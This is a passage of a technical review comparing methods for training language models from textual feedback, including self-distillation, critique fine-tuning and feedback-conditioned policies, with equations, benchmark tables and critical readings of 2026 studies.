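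The difference in log-probability can also favour a wrong token even when the feedback supports the right one, as *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out. Suppose feedback raises the probability of the right token from 0.80 to 0.90 and that of a wrong one from 0.01 to 0.04. The right token gets an advantage of 0.12, but the wrong one gets 1.39 because its probability has quadrupled. In SDPO the effect is limited, since the wrong token's advantage falls to zero once the student also gives it a probability of 0.04. It would be more harmful in a method that calculated the advantage once and kept using it as a reward.

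### Learning from the second attempt

In February 2026, Song and colleagues proposed a version in which the model writes a revision. The model makes a first attempt $o$, reads a critique $c$ and writes a second attempt $o'$. Training then makes good second attempts more likely in response to the original prompt, with no critique in the input. For $N$ pairs of attempts at the same prompt, the update is

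$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(R(x, o'_i) - b\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o'_i \mid x), \qquad b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(x, o_j)$$

where $R$ is the reward and $b$ is the average reward of the first attempts.

The choice of $b$ affects whether the model learns from successful revisions. Suppose one of four first attempts is right and all four revisions are right. Subtracting the average reward of the revisions, as GRPO would, gives every revision an advantage of zero, so the model would learn nothing from the most useful feedback. Subtracting the average reward of the first attempts instead gives each revision an advantage of 0.75. A failed revision would get −0.25 and become less likely. RFT on revisions only discards failures and can't make them less likely, and it did worse in Song and colleagues' tests.

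They also left out a standard correction. The revisions come from a model that has read the critique, so an unbiased estimate would multiply each one's contribution by $\pi_\theta(o' \mid x) / \pi_\theta(o' \mid x, o, c)$. This ratio is a product over all the revision's tokens. If each token is 2% less likely without the critique, a 500-token revision gets a weight of about 0.00004, and a few unusual responses with much larger weights dominate the update. Training was more stable and the model more accurate without the correction than with it, even when the weights were capped.

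SDPO doesn't require written revisions, and it doesn't need a reward if the feedback is informative enough. But it trains the model to match the self-teacher's prediction even when that prediction is wrong. Song and colleagues' version checks each revision against a reward before learning from it. They object that Hübotter and colleagues don't optimise a reward directly.

### Predicting the feedback as an extra task

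Song and colleagues' other method adds the CFT objective to reinforcement learning. While GRPO trains the model over two turns, an additional loss trains it to predict the critique of each attempt:

$$\max_\theta\; J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, o)\big]$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the additional task. Unlike in the original CFT study, the responses always come from the current model, which is trained at the same time with a reward on its answers.

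The researchers justify this with a mathematical analysis of early training. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it needs about a thousand attempts to get a usable estimate from the reward alone, and even then the successes may affect only a few aspects of how it represents problems. But every failure comes with a critique, so predicting critiques can change other aspects from the start. The analysis assumes a fixed set of responses and a model much simpler than a real network, so it gives a possible reason for the benefit but doesn't prove it.

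In the experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned from critiques by the far larger Qwen3-235B. The table shows the quality of the model's first answer, written without feedback. Scores are percentages, except in the last two rows, which use a scale from 1 to 10.

| Task | Before training | GRPO, one turn | GRPO, two turns | Learning from the second attempt | Predicting the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
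| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

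Both methods beat both forms of GRPO on every task in the table. The gains are very large on two of the puzzles and much smaller in mathematics. Two-turn GRPO is the fairest comparison, since that model received critiques from the same large judge but had no separate objective for learning from them.

Two-turn training raised first-answer accuracy on Binary Matrix from 12.5% to 95.0%, an exception to the claim that it does little for first answers. In some tasks, learning to revise evidently improves the first attempt without any distillation.

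Predicting feedback also gave the model some ability to correct itself. When it critiqued and revised its own answers over several rounds, it improved more than a model whose self-critiques had been trained only with rewards, though the benefit levelled off after a few rounds. Wang, Yue and Chen's CFT model did not improve when it checked its own work. This may be because its training included no revisions, whereas Song and colleagues rewarded good ones.

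### Reference solutions in place of feedback

On-Policy Self-Distillation gives the self-teacher a reference solution, prepared before training, in place of a comment on the student's response. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, compare it to a student who gets stuck on a problem, reads the solution and works out why it is right. The student model answers from the problem alone. The self-teacher reads the problem and the reference solution $r$, along with a request to write a new solution, and assigns probabilities to the student's tokens. *One Teacher, Many Views* (2026) gives the standard loss as

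$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, r, o_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, o_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where $\bar\theta$ stands for fixed weights and $T$ is the length of the response. This is the forward divergence, with the self-teacher first. Cui, Li and Li (2026), in *A Brief Overview*, write the loss with the reverse divergence instead and describe a mixture of the two as an alternative.

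The main difference from SDPO is that $r$ doesn't depend on $o$. Nobody has to judge the student's response, so the method takes little extra work wherever solutions already exist. But the input doesn't show where the response went wrong, so the self-teacher has to infer this from the solution. The self-teacher may also lower the probability of a valid alternative. For example, if the reference solution to the list-flattening problem uses recursion, training may push a student that begins a correct loop towards recursion. *One Teacher, Many Views* attempts to reduce this dependence on a single solution.

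SDPO works in nearly the same way when it uses a successful response from the group as feedback, as it did for the science questions. The solution comes from the student, so it is usually closer to the student's own style, but SDPO has no such solution to use until the student succeeds at least once.

### Regenerating answers after failure

*MulFeRL* uses feedback to help the model with problems it fails to solve, but doesn't distill that feedback. The model first makes eight attempts at a problem. If only some succeed, it is trained with ordinary GRPO, and if all succeed, it needs no update. If all fail, GPT-4o summarises what went wrong and suggests how to fix it. The program inserts this feedback at the start of the model's reasoning, and the model makes eight new attempts. It gets at most two such rounds.

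When some of the new attempts succeed and others fail, GRPO compares them with one another. When all of them succeed, GRPO again has nothing to compare, so a separate loss makes the new successes more likely relative to the previous round's failures. If all of them still fail, the model doesn't learn from the problem. The comments are therefore never a training target, and the model is updated only when a checker has confirmed at least one success.

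MulFeRL's updates after feedback train the model with the feedback still in its input. Any improvement in unaided answers therefore depends on transfer through the shared weights, and proponents of self-distillation consider that transfer unreliable. The results nevertheless favour MulFeRL. The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics, science and reasoning benchmarks, without feedback at test time.

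| Model | Before training | GRPO | SDPO | Predicting the feedback | MulFeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.2 | 39.6 | 38.8 | 39.1 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 50.3 | 61.2 | 61.5 | 62.8 | 68.4 |

SDPO scored about the same as GRPO on both models, as did feedback prediction on Qwen2.5-7B. Neither approached the large gains its developers had reported on other tasks, although GPT-4o supplied the feedback for all three feedback methods. But the MulFeRL researchers ran the competing methods themselves and may have tuned them less carefully than their own. MulFeRL also samples up to three times as many responses on hard problems, and the comparison matched the number of updates more closely than the amount of computation.

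In an ablation, Qwen2.5-7B scored 16.0% on AIME 2024 without new attempts after failure, the same as GRPO. Adding new attempts raised the score to 19.7%, and adding the loss that compares successes with earlier failures raised it further to 24.0%. Along with the Binary Matrix result, this suggests that a model can improve its unaided answers by practising with feedback, at least when the problems are ones it would otherwise always fail.

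### Use in a deployed model

At least one developer, the AI code editor company Cursor, says it used self-distillation from feedback to train a released model. It writes of its coding model, "we trained Composer 2.5 with targeted textual feedback". TechTalks' *How Cursor’s Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* described the training in May 2026. Composer 2.5 started from the open weights of Kimi 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

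Cursor's agents can take many steps to finish a task, and it's hard to tell from a reward at the end which step went wrong. When a message could have been better, Cursor writes a short hint describing the improvement it wants and inserts it just before that message. For example, if the agent tried to use a tool that doesn't exist, the hint might list the available tools. The model with the hint in its input is the teacher, and the model without it is the student. A KL loss then moves the student's probabilities for that message towards the teacher's.

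Like the feedback in SDPO, the hint corrects a fault, but it applies to a single step instead of a whole response. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 with this loss alongside reinforcement learning, after further pretraining on code, so the model's overall performance doesn't show how much the hints contributed.

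## How good the feedback has to be

Careful feedback is expensive, and researchers disagree about how much of it CFT, the FCP and self-distillation need. Wang, Yue and Chen want better critiques for CFT than GPT-4o's. Luo and colleagues hold that an FCP can learn from any "non-deceptive" feedback, even if it doesn't break down the response in detail. For self-distillation, Cursor writes hints for individual messages. Each position follows from where the feedback appears in the training objective.

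### What each objective requires

The CFT loss is lowest when the model writes the same critiques as the reviewer, with the same frequencies. A model that reaches this minimum therefore misses the same errors as the reviewer, and its critiques have the same length and vocabulary. If the reviewer writes only "unclear and incomplete", the model will too.

For an FCP, any factor in $p_{\text{env}}(c \mid x, o)$ that is the same for every response cancels in Bayes' rule, so a comment's usefulness depends only on how much more often it follows good responses than bad ones. The comment doesn't have to explain anything. If a reviewer wrote "blue" after good solutions and "green" after bad ones, a developer could get good solutions by asking the model for "blue".

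Self-distillation learns nothing from feedback that leaves the model's token predictions unchanged, such as the word "blue", however well that feedback separates good responses from bad. The model must already be able to infer from the feedback which tokens to change. Training also teaches the model every other change the feedback causes in its predictions, including changes in wording unrelated to correctness.

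The toy case shows how random mistakes affect CFT and the FCP. Suppose the reviewer accidentally reverses some share of the verdicts. The last column gives the chance that the original reviewer would judge a response from the FCP "correct".

| Verdicts reversed | CFT: probability of "correct" for A, B, C | FCP given "correct": share of A, B, C | Chance of a deserved "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.38, 0.51, 0.11 | 0.76 |
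| 20% | 0.74, 0.68, 0.26 | 0.31, 0.42, 0.27 | 0.64 |
| 40% | 0.58, 0.56, 0.42 | 0.23, 0.34, 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.47 |

Noise in the verdicts changes the probabilities CFT learns, but the more likely verdict on each response stays the same until half the verdicts are wrong. A model that always gave its more likely verdict would judge as well after 40% noise as after none. The FCP and RFT, which have the same solution here, get steadily worse as noise increases, so CFT tolerates mistakes better in this respect. Systematic mistakes are worse for both CFT and the FCP, because more data doesn't average them out.

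### Weaker critics for CFT

Wang, Yue and Chen trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on critiques from GPT-4o and from the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The model averaged 57.1 over six mathematics benchmarks with GPT-4o's critiques and 52.0 with GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o-mini's critiques were still slightly more useful than GPT-4o's own solutions, since SFT on those solutions gave an average of 50.4. But on the easy problems of GSM8K, training on GPT-4o-mini's critiques lowered the model's score from 91.6 to 84.5, while training on GPT-4o's lowered it only to 90.9.

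This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy, because the two critics may also have differed in how much they explained and how often they included a full solution. Wang, Yue and Chen give no error rate for GPT-4o-mini. They checked 50 of GPT-4o's critiques by hand and found inaccuracies in about 20%, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 33%.

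In one of the faulty critiques, GPT-4o repeats the reasoning of a sound answer about points on a high-dimensional sphere, remarks that it could be clearer, and concludes that the answer is wrong. In another, GPT-4o reviews a student's solution to $\frac{43}{5}x^2 + 5x + \frac{28}{5} = 0$, which gives $(-5 \pm i\sqrt{4191})/86$ instead of the correct $(-25 \pm i\sqrt{4191})/86$. It invents a multiplication to make two inconsistent lines agree and approves the answer. Wang, Yue and Chen were looking for errors in the critiques, but the correction they print is also wrong, because it keeps the student's value of 238 for $4ac$, which is really 192.64.

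CFT still raised the model's average by 19 points with this data. If the toy case is a fair guide, scattered errors would do little damage. The critiques also affect answers only indirectly. The drop with GPT-4o-mini shows that the choice of critic matters, but the drop may depend more on what the critiques contain than on how many verdicts are right.

### CFT on brief comments

Luo and colleagues tried CFT on the short, vague reviews they had collected for the FCP, and the model performed far worse than it had before the training.

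| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.5 | 6.7 | 63.8 | 28.3 | 28.6 | 27.0 |
| After CFT on brief reviews | 1.7 | 0.0 | 27.0 | 9.2 | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Share of the score kept | 23% | 0% | 42% | 33% | 27% | 34% |

Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that CFT needs detailed critiques and that the FCP doesn't. But the model may not have lost any mathematical ability. It had just learned to write a few words of assessment after a mathematics problem and a solution, and it may have written something similar when given a problem alone. A scoring program would mark a response like "correct and clear" as a failure to answer.

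The harder benchmarks lost a larger share of their scores. That would make sense if the model still tried to solve the problems but wrote less working, since hard problems need more of it. If it had instead replaced a fixed share of its answers with reviews and solved the rest as before, every benchmark would have lost about the same share of its score. However, the AIME figures come from very few problems, and the benchmarks differ in other ways.

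Luo and colleagues report no response lengths or sample answers for this run. They could distinguish between the explanations by counting the responses that contain no final answer, or by starting each response with the opening words of a worked solution and letting the model continue. If accuracy recovered in the second test, the brief reviews would have changed how the model responds without reducing its ability to solve the problems.

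Under either explanation, CFT as Luo and colleagues ran it failed for a developer who wants answers. The result is weaker evidence about critiques that are merely short, because Wang, Yue and Chen's shortened critiques, which still had room for reasoning, worked almost as well as the full set. The comparison does support the expectation about the FCP. Comments of a few adjectives were terrible training targets for CFT, but the FCP's offline stage used the same kind of comment as a condition and raised the average to 28.8.

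### Users and reviewers in the FCP

In the online FCP, replacing professional reviews with comments written like those of ordinary users, such as "That looks right to me, concise and easy to follow," lowered the average from 35.3 to 32.8. This 2.5-point drop is no larger than the effect of some changes in batch size, so colloquial wording seems to hurt performance only slightly.

These simulated users had more information than real users, however, because GPT-5-nano had access to the correct final answer. One printed comment reads, "the final answer matches the number I was expecting". Real users often ask a question because they don't know the answer, and they may praise a wrong answer that is stated confidently. The experiment therefore tests whether an FCP can handle vague language from a reviewer with access to the correct answer.

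The word "non-deceptive" only partly covers this problem. A reviewer can be honest but unable to tell correct responses from incorrect ones, and the FCP can't learn about correctness from that reviewer's feedback.

### Critiques that follow the student's own steps

In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) kept the student (Qwen3-1.7B) and the mathematics problems the same and changed what they gave the self-teacher. It was given either a reference solution or a critique by QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model that had been given both the student's attempt and the reference solution. They also trained the student with GRPO, using only right-or-wrong rewards.

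They instructed the critic to copy the student's steps word for word up to the first mistake, replace the mistaken step with a correct one in the same notation, and continue in the student's style to the final answer.

Each model then answered 30 test problems 12 times.

| Training | Average accuracy | Problems where the most common answer was right | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
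| GRPO | 19.72% | 26.67% | 76.67% |
| Self-distillation, reference solution | 30.56% | 43.33% | 86.67% |
| Self-distillation, step-by-step critique | 35.83% | 56.67% | 90.00% |

Average accuracy with the critique was 16.11 points higher than with GRPO and 5.27 points higher than with the reference solution. The 5.27-point lead is 19 more correct answers out of 360. Kara and Ersoy used the test problems to choose the best checkpoint for each measure, and with only 30 problems, chance could have raised the scores considerably. By the end of training, self-distillation led GRPO by about 8 points, about half the lead at the best checkpoints. GRPO also had no help from a larger model.

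The paper describes this as a comparison of feedback with a solution, but its critique is itself a complete corrected solution. The comparison is therefore between a solution that follows the student's attempt and one written without seeing it. That makes the result more interesting, because both texts lead to the right answer and differ mainly in how closely they match the student's wording.

Kara and Ersoy explain the difference by plotting the advantage of each token in sample responses. When the student solved a problem correctly, the aligned critique gave positive advantages throughout. The reference solution gave negative advantages almost everywhere because it phrased the same mathematics differently, so training on it would discourage a correct answer for its style. When the student made a mistake, the aligned critique gave a sharp cluster of negative advantages just after the mistake,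 while the reference solution again penalised nearly the whole response.

Changing how much of the attempt the critic repeated changed the signal as well.

| What the self-teacher reads | Effect on the student's correct steps | Effect on the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A reference solution in other words | Less likely | Less likely |
| The whole attempt, with a correction after the mistake | More likely | More likely |
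| For a correct attempt, only a statement that it is correct | Less likely | – |
| The correct steps, with the mistake replaced | More likely | Less likely |

Even accurate feedback can push training in the wrong direction. If a critic quotes "12 + 5 = 18" and says the answer should be 17, the self-teacher may still assign "18" a higher probability because it has just read it. Kara and Ersoy suspect this is caused by induction heads, parts of a language model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current text and raise the probability of whatever followed it. This would also explain why Hübotter and colleagues' self-teacher repeated its mistakes more often when its prompt included the failed attempt. Kara and Ersoy's remedy is more selective than leaving out the attempt, since copying helps wherever the student was right. They didn't test the mechanism directly. When the student ran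 out of space before reaching an answer, their critic wrote a mostly new solution, and the advantages looked like those from a reference solution.

Other work also supports the view that a complete solution isn't necessarily the best context, but doesn't agree on what should replace it. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, concludes that full solutions transfer least well and that something more abstract looks best. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) cites a study that found no single context that was always best. According to *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026), some researchers have achieved gains without showing the self-teacher a solution to the problem, so part of the benefit must come from a general change in how the model responds when its input includes extra text.

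### Measuring the value of feedback before training

If self-distillation can only pass on what the self-teacher gets from the feedback, a developer should be able to measure that before training. He, Sieber and Saponati (2026) tested this on programming problems from LiveCodeBench in *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*. They first measured the model's accuracy on a validation set with and without the self-teacher's extra context. They then trained the model for 50 updates and compared the initial accuracy gap with the student's improvement.

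They used six kinds of context:

- nothing beyond the original prompt, as a control
- a general guide to programming, with checklists and advice on edge cases
- error messages and test results from a failed attempt
- hints that a language model extracted from another attempt's correct solution
- the model's own solution if it was correct, and otherwise the test feedback
- a correct solution from another attempt, together with the test feedback

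For Qwen3-8B, the six average results lie close to a straight line, which accounts for 94.9% of their variation ($R^2 = 0.949$). The line has a slope of 1.49 and predicts that a context that raises accuracy by 10 points before training will lead to a gain of about 14.6 points after training, without the context. Four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and all with the last kind of context, gave almost the same slope and an $R^2$ of 0.977.

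A slope above 1 doesn't necessarily mean that students overtake their teachers. He et al. used more random sampling to measure the initial gap than to measure the final improvement, and the self-teacher also improved during training.

Olmo-3-7B-Instruct gave an even better fit, with an $R^2$ of 0.996, but this seems to rest on only three data points. He and colleagues report a correlation of 0.998 with a p-value of 0.043, which is about what three points would give; six would give a far smaller p-value. The slope was only 0.66, so the same 10-point gap would predict a gain of about 7 points for Olmo, less than half of Qwen's. A developer therefore can't apply one model's line to another, and needs several training runs to fit a new one.

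He and colleagues say they confirmed the law with leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each context from the others. But the $R^2$ values they report are identical to those of the lines fitted to all the points, so they don't show how well the law predicts a context left out of the fit. The researchers also excluded their Qwen3-14B runs as inconclusive, and some other contexts because they had too few repetitions.

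Testing whether feedback helps the model when it is in the prompt takes little compute. The result is useful even if its relationship to the gains from training is too imprecise to call a law. If the feedback doesn't help in the prompt, there is little reason to expect it to help after training.

If Kara and Ersoy are right, the gap in accuracy can't fully explain how much a student learns. Their reference solutions and critiques both contained the correct final answer, so both self-teachers could probably reach it, yet the students learned different amounts. Kara and Ersoy didn't report their self-teachers' accuracy. Measuring it would show whether the predictive law fails to account for the harm from needless rewording.

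### When the feedback is wrong

*Learning from Consensus and Disagreement* (2026) points out that most self-distillation methods assume their context comes from a reliable outside source. This assumption matters because language models are easily swayed by mistaken criticism.

In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), researchers told a chemistry model that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were. The model abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. Compared with a neutral request to review the answer, this criticism lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 9.2 points. The drop was largest after preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between answers.

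These rates imply a fairly strict limit on reviewer errors. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and a reviewer marks every incorrect answer as wrong, but also some of the correct ones. At the rates above, the reviewer does more harm than good if it marks more than about 19–27% of the correct answers as wrong.

Models are also more likely to accept a false claim when it appears to come from an expert. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave four models multiple-choice questions along with a false claim about the answer. When a model had answered a question correctly under a neutral prompt, it switched to the named wrong option 41.1% of the time if the claim was attributed to an expert and 12.5% of the time if it was attributed to a majority. Ravikiran and Vohra caution that deferring to an expert isn't always irrational. The self-teacher's prompt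 in Kara and Ersoy's experiment introduces the critique as "Expert feedback", so a mistaken critique there would carry a label that models tend to follow.

Correct feedback is easier to use when it is more detailed. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) planted errors in responses and asked models to revise them. Gemini-3-Flash dealt with the problem in 81.7% of cases without feedback, in 84.9% when a simulated user said only that the response was wrong, and in 90.9% when the user named the problem without giving the fix. In one of the four categories, saying only that the response was wrong made results worse.

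A model would learn different things from the same false comment under each of the three training methods. Suppose a model writes a function that correctly flattens lists nested to any depth, and a reviewer wrongly says it fails on nested lists.

- CFT would train the model to make this complaint about working code. If other reviewers judge similar code correctly, the mistake should fade into the average, and its effect on the model's own code would in any case be indirect.
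- An FCP would associate the working function with a complaint. The function would become slightly less likely when a user asks for praiseworthy code, but one mislabelled example among many would do little harm.
- In self-distillation, the self-teacher might accept the complaint and lower the probability of the very tokens that make the function work. The student would then learn to avoid them when it has no feedback at all.

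Self-distillation is therefore the most exposed to false criticism, and true comments on other answers may not make up for the harm. In the chemistry experiment, the model changed correct answers when falsely told they were wrong several times as often as it fixed mistakes when correctly told about them. The harm is limited because a comment that doesn't change the model's predictions produces no advantage. A stronger model might resist false comments while still using true ones, but the chemistry results suggest that some post-training makes models more compliant instead.

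Developers can reduce the risk by checking what the feedback leads to, as Song and colleagues' method and *MulFeRL* do. Error messages from running code are also safer than opinions. *Le Critique* (2026) suggests instead giving the extra information only to a value function, a model that estimates how much reward to expect. The reward then still determines which policy is best, whereas self-distillation makes the self-teacher's predictions a goal in themselves. However, a value function can't use comments on a finished response, the kind of feedback that CFT, the FCP and SDPO start from.

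Tayal and colleagues think developers should train dedicated feedback models to locate errors, give usable advice and state their confidence accurately. Such a critic would suit every method, though some abilities matter more to one method than to another. An FCP gains most from consistent verdicts, while self-distillation also needs the critic to find the error and phrase the correction well.

### An experiment on one set of feedback

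None of these studies compares the methods on the same feedback at several levels of quality. Luo and colleagues come closest, but they used only one kind of comment and may have measured the effect of a change of format.

A fuller test would use one set of problems and one model's attempts at them, with the first error in each attempt marked. A single writer would write three comments on every attempt, one that gives only a verdict, one that names the error, and one that replaces the faulty step. The researchers would then falsify 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of each kind of comment. In one version they would choose which comments to falsify at random, and in another they would concentrate the false comments on one type of problem, since only random mistakes should average out.

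The researchers would train a copy of the model on each set with RFT, CFT, the offline FCP and self-distillation. Self-distillation normally uses fresh responses, so all the methods should first learn from the same saved attempts. A second experiment would use fresh responses and comments. The researchers would test every model without feedback, except that the FCP would still get its usual favourable comment. They would also report the length of the answers and the share with no final answer, to catch the problem that makes the CFT result hard to interpret. Before training, they would measure how much each kind of comment improves the self-teacher.

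If the derivations are right, CFT should do badly with bare verdicts, but random mistakes should do it little harm. The FCP should work with bare verdicts and get steadily worse as more of them are false. Self-distillation should improve most when the feedback replaces steps, and suffer most when those replacements are false. If CFT still beat RFT when many of the critiques were falsified, its benefit could hardly come from learning to judge correctly. If the FCP did no better with feedback that names faults than with bare verdicts, the argument that reducing feedback to a score loses useful information would be much weaker.

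## Whether gains from self-distillation hold on new problems

Hübotter and colleagues reported that SDPO needed fewer sampled responses than GRPO and often reached higher accuracy. Proponents of self-distillation also claim that it generalises better than reinforcement learning. Critics reply that the student mainly learns to write like a self-teacher that already knows the answer, and that this works on familiar problems but fails on new ones.

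SDPO's developers see its shorter responses as a sign of more efficient reasoning, while critics think the missing text includes checks that a model needs when it doesn't know the answer.

### Doubt that only the student needs

Copying a better-informed teacher could lower a model's success rate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model is partway through a problem. It continues with "wait" 20% of the time, rechecks its work and gets the right answer in 60% of those cases. Otherwise it continues with "so" and gets the right answer 30% of the time, which makes its overall success rate 36%. A self-teacher that has read the solution has little need to recheck its work, so it might give "wait" a probability of only 5%. A student that copied this probability would succeed 31.5% of the time.

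Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, argue that this happens in practice. They chose 100 mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved between an eighth and half of the time, and gave the model different amounts of help. They counted uses of ten words that usually signal doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "check".

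| Extra text in the input | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution's final write-up only | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response the model wrote after reading the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, including its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The write-up raised accuracy by 48 points but hardly changed how the model wrote. Expressions of doubt nearly disappeared from its writing only when it had a complete line of reasoning to follow.

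Kim and colleagues describe the contexts by how much they reveal about an ideal correct response $o^*$:

$$I(o^*; c \mid x) = H(o^* \mid x) - H(o^* \mid x, c)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so $I$ is the uncertainty that the context $c$ removes. They never estimate $I$. They show that the full solution reveals at least as much as either of the other two texts, but not which of those two reveals more. The smooth relationship they draw between information and doubt is therefore partly an assumption.

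### What the student loses

To test whether the change in style affects ability, the researchers ran ordinary SFT on the same model with two sets of 800 correct responses. The model had written one set without help and the other after reading full solutions. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 was 54.8% before training, 51.0% after training on the unaided responses, and 20.2% after training on the solution-guided ones. Training on the guided responses also lowered accuracy on the much easier MATH500 from 92.2% to 65.5%. However, the guided responses were about a sixth as long, so this test doesn't show whether accuracy fell because they expressed less doubt or because they included less working.

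The researchers then trained models with SDPO on about 14,000 varied mathematics problems, with a full solution in the self-teacher's input. AIME 2024 accuracy fell by about 12% of its original value for Qwen3-8B, 41% for the DeepSeek model and 46% for Qwen3-1.7B. GRPO raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0%. With only the final write-up in the self-teacher's input, accuracy fell less but still ended below its starting point.

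One printed example shows this kind of mistake. The task is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that certain sums are correct. The SDPO model correctly found that the digits in each column must add up to 9 and that the top row must add up to 8, but it then left out the top-row condition and answered 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. The GRPO model kept that condition, checked its work several times and gave the correct answer, 45.

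The most direct test of the explanation used GRPO instead of self-distillation. During training, the researchers gave every word of doubt an advantage of −0.5 or lower, even in correct responses. The model wrote less and became less accurate, though its accuracy fell less than with SDPO. Suppressing these words evidently does some harm, but that doesn't show that their loss explains most of SDPO's decline. The penalty may also have disrupted correct responses in other ways.

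### Few problems or many

SDPO also made responses shorter in chemistry, but there accuracy rose. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the problems are. The chemistry questions come from only six types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and the test questions are of the same types. A model that has practised a procedure many times can carry it out without expressing doubt.

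They tested this by training Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With 128 or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high training scores and made responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, SDPO's training score fell behind GRPO's.

On new problems, GRPO's accuracy improved as the researchers added training problems. SDPO reduced accuracy most when it trained on the fewest problems, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 and MATH500 was still below the original model's after training on the full dataset. A larger variety of problems thus made SDPO's training less successful but its effect on new problems less harmful. The researchers' conclusion that doubt becomes more valuable as tasks become more diverse therefore fits the training scores better than the test scores. However, on AMC23, an easier competition, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 67% to 73% with responses half as long.

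### Branching points in long reasoning

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They trained five such models on 15,000 mathematics problems, with a reference solution in the self-teacher's input. They sampled 16 answers to each of 90 competition problems, with up to 38,912 tokens per answer.

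| Model | Average accuracy before | After self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% |

The damage depended on the token limit. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the originals or better, because they finished more of their answers within the limit. With 32,000 tokens or more, they did no better and often worse, which a developer who tested only at the lower limits would have missed.

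Kaur and colleagues tested whether the loss in accuracy came from the 4,096-token limit on training responses, which might have trained the models to stop writing long responses. They trained Qwen3-1.7B under the same limit, with the larger Qwen3-8B as its teacher. Accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when the teacher was given only the problem, but fell to 35.0% when it was also given a solution, so the limit alone can't account for the loss.

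To explain the loss, the researchers looked at forks, positions in a response where several different continuations are plausible. They counted a position as a fork if the teacher's most likely next token had a probability below 0.25, and as a "lock" if it was above 0.65. On long reasoning by Qwen3-4B, the median share of forks fell from 8.3% to 3.5% when the self-teacher read the full solution, while the share of locks rose from about 69% to 77%. On responses by a related model without long reasoning, forks stayed near 6% and locks near 78%. This account is broader than that of Kim and colleagues, because words of doubt mark only some of the forks.

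The researchers also scored each response with two teachers. The teacher given a solution strongly discouraged "But wait" in a response that ended in a wrong answer. It also discouraged "but" and "maybe" in a response that was about to reach the right answer, so it wasn't only discouraging unhelpful hesitation.

The trained models' vocabulary changed little. Per 1,000 tokens, verification words fell from 1.63 to 1.35, backtracking words from 6.45 to 6.29 and hedging words from 3.79 to 3.62. The drops of a few per cent in backtracking and hedging seem too small to account for the lost accuracy, unless the missing words came at unusually important moments. Kaur and colleagues don't claim to have shown that lost forks cause the decline.

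Their contrast between models with and without long reasoning is also less clear when the training task is Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. The two models without long reasoning gained 0.6 points each. Of the two with long reasoning, one lost 1.1 points and the other gained 1.6, the largest gain of the four.

### Programming, with new problems in the test

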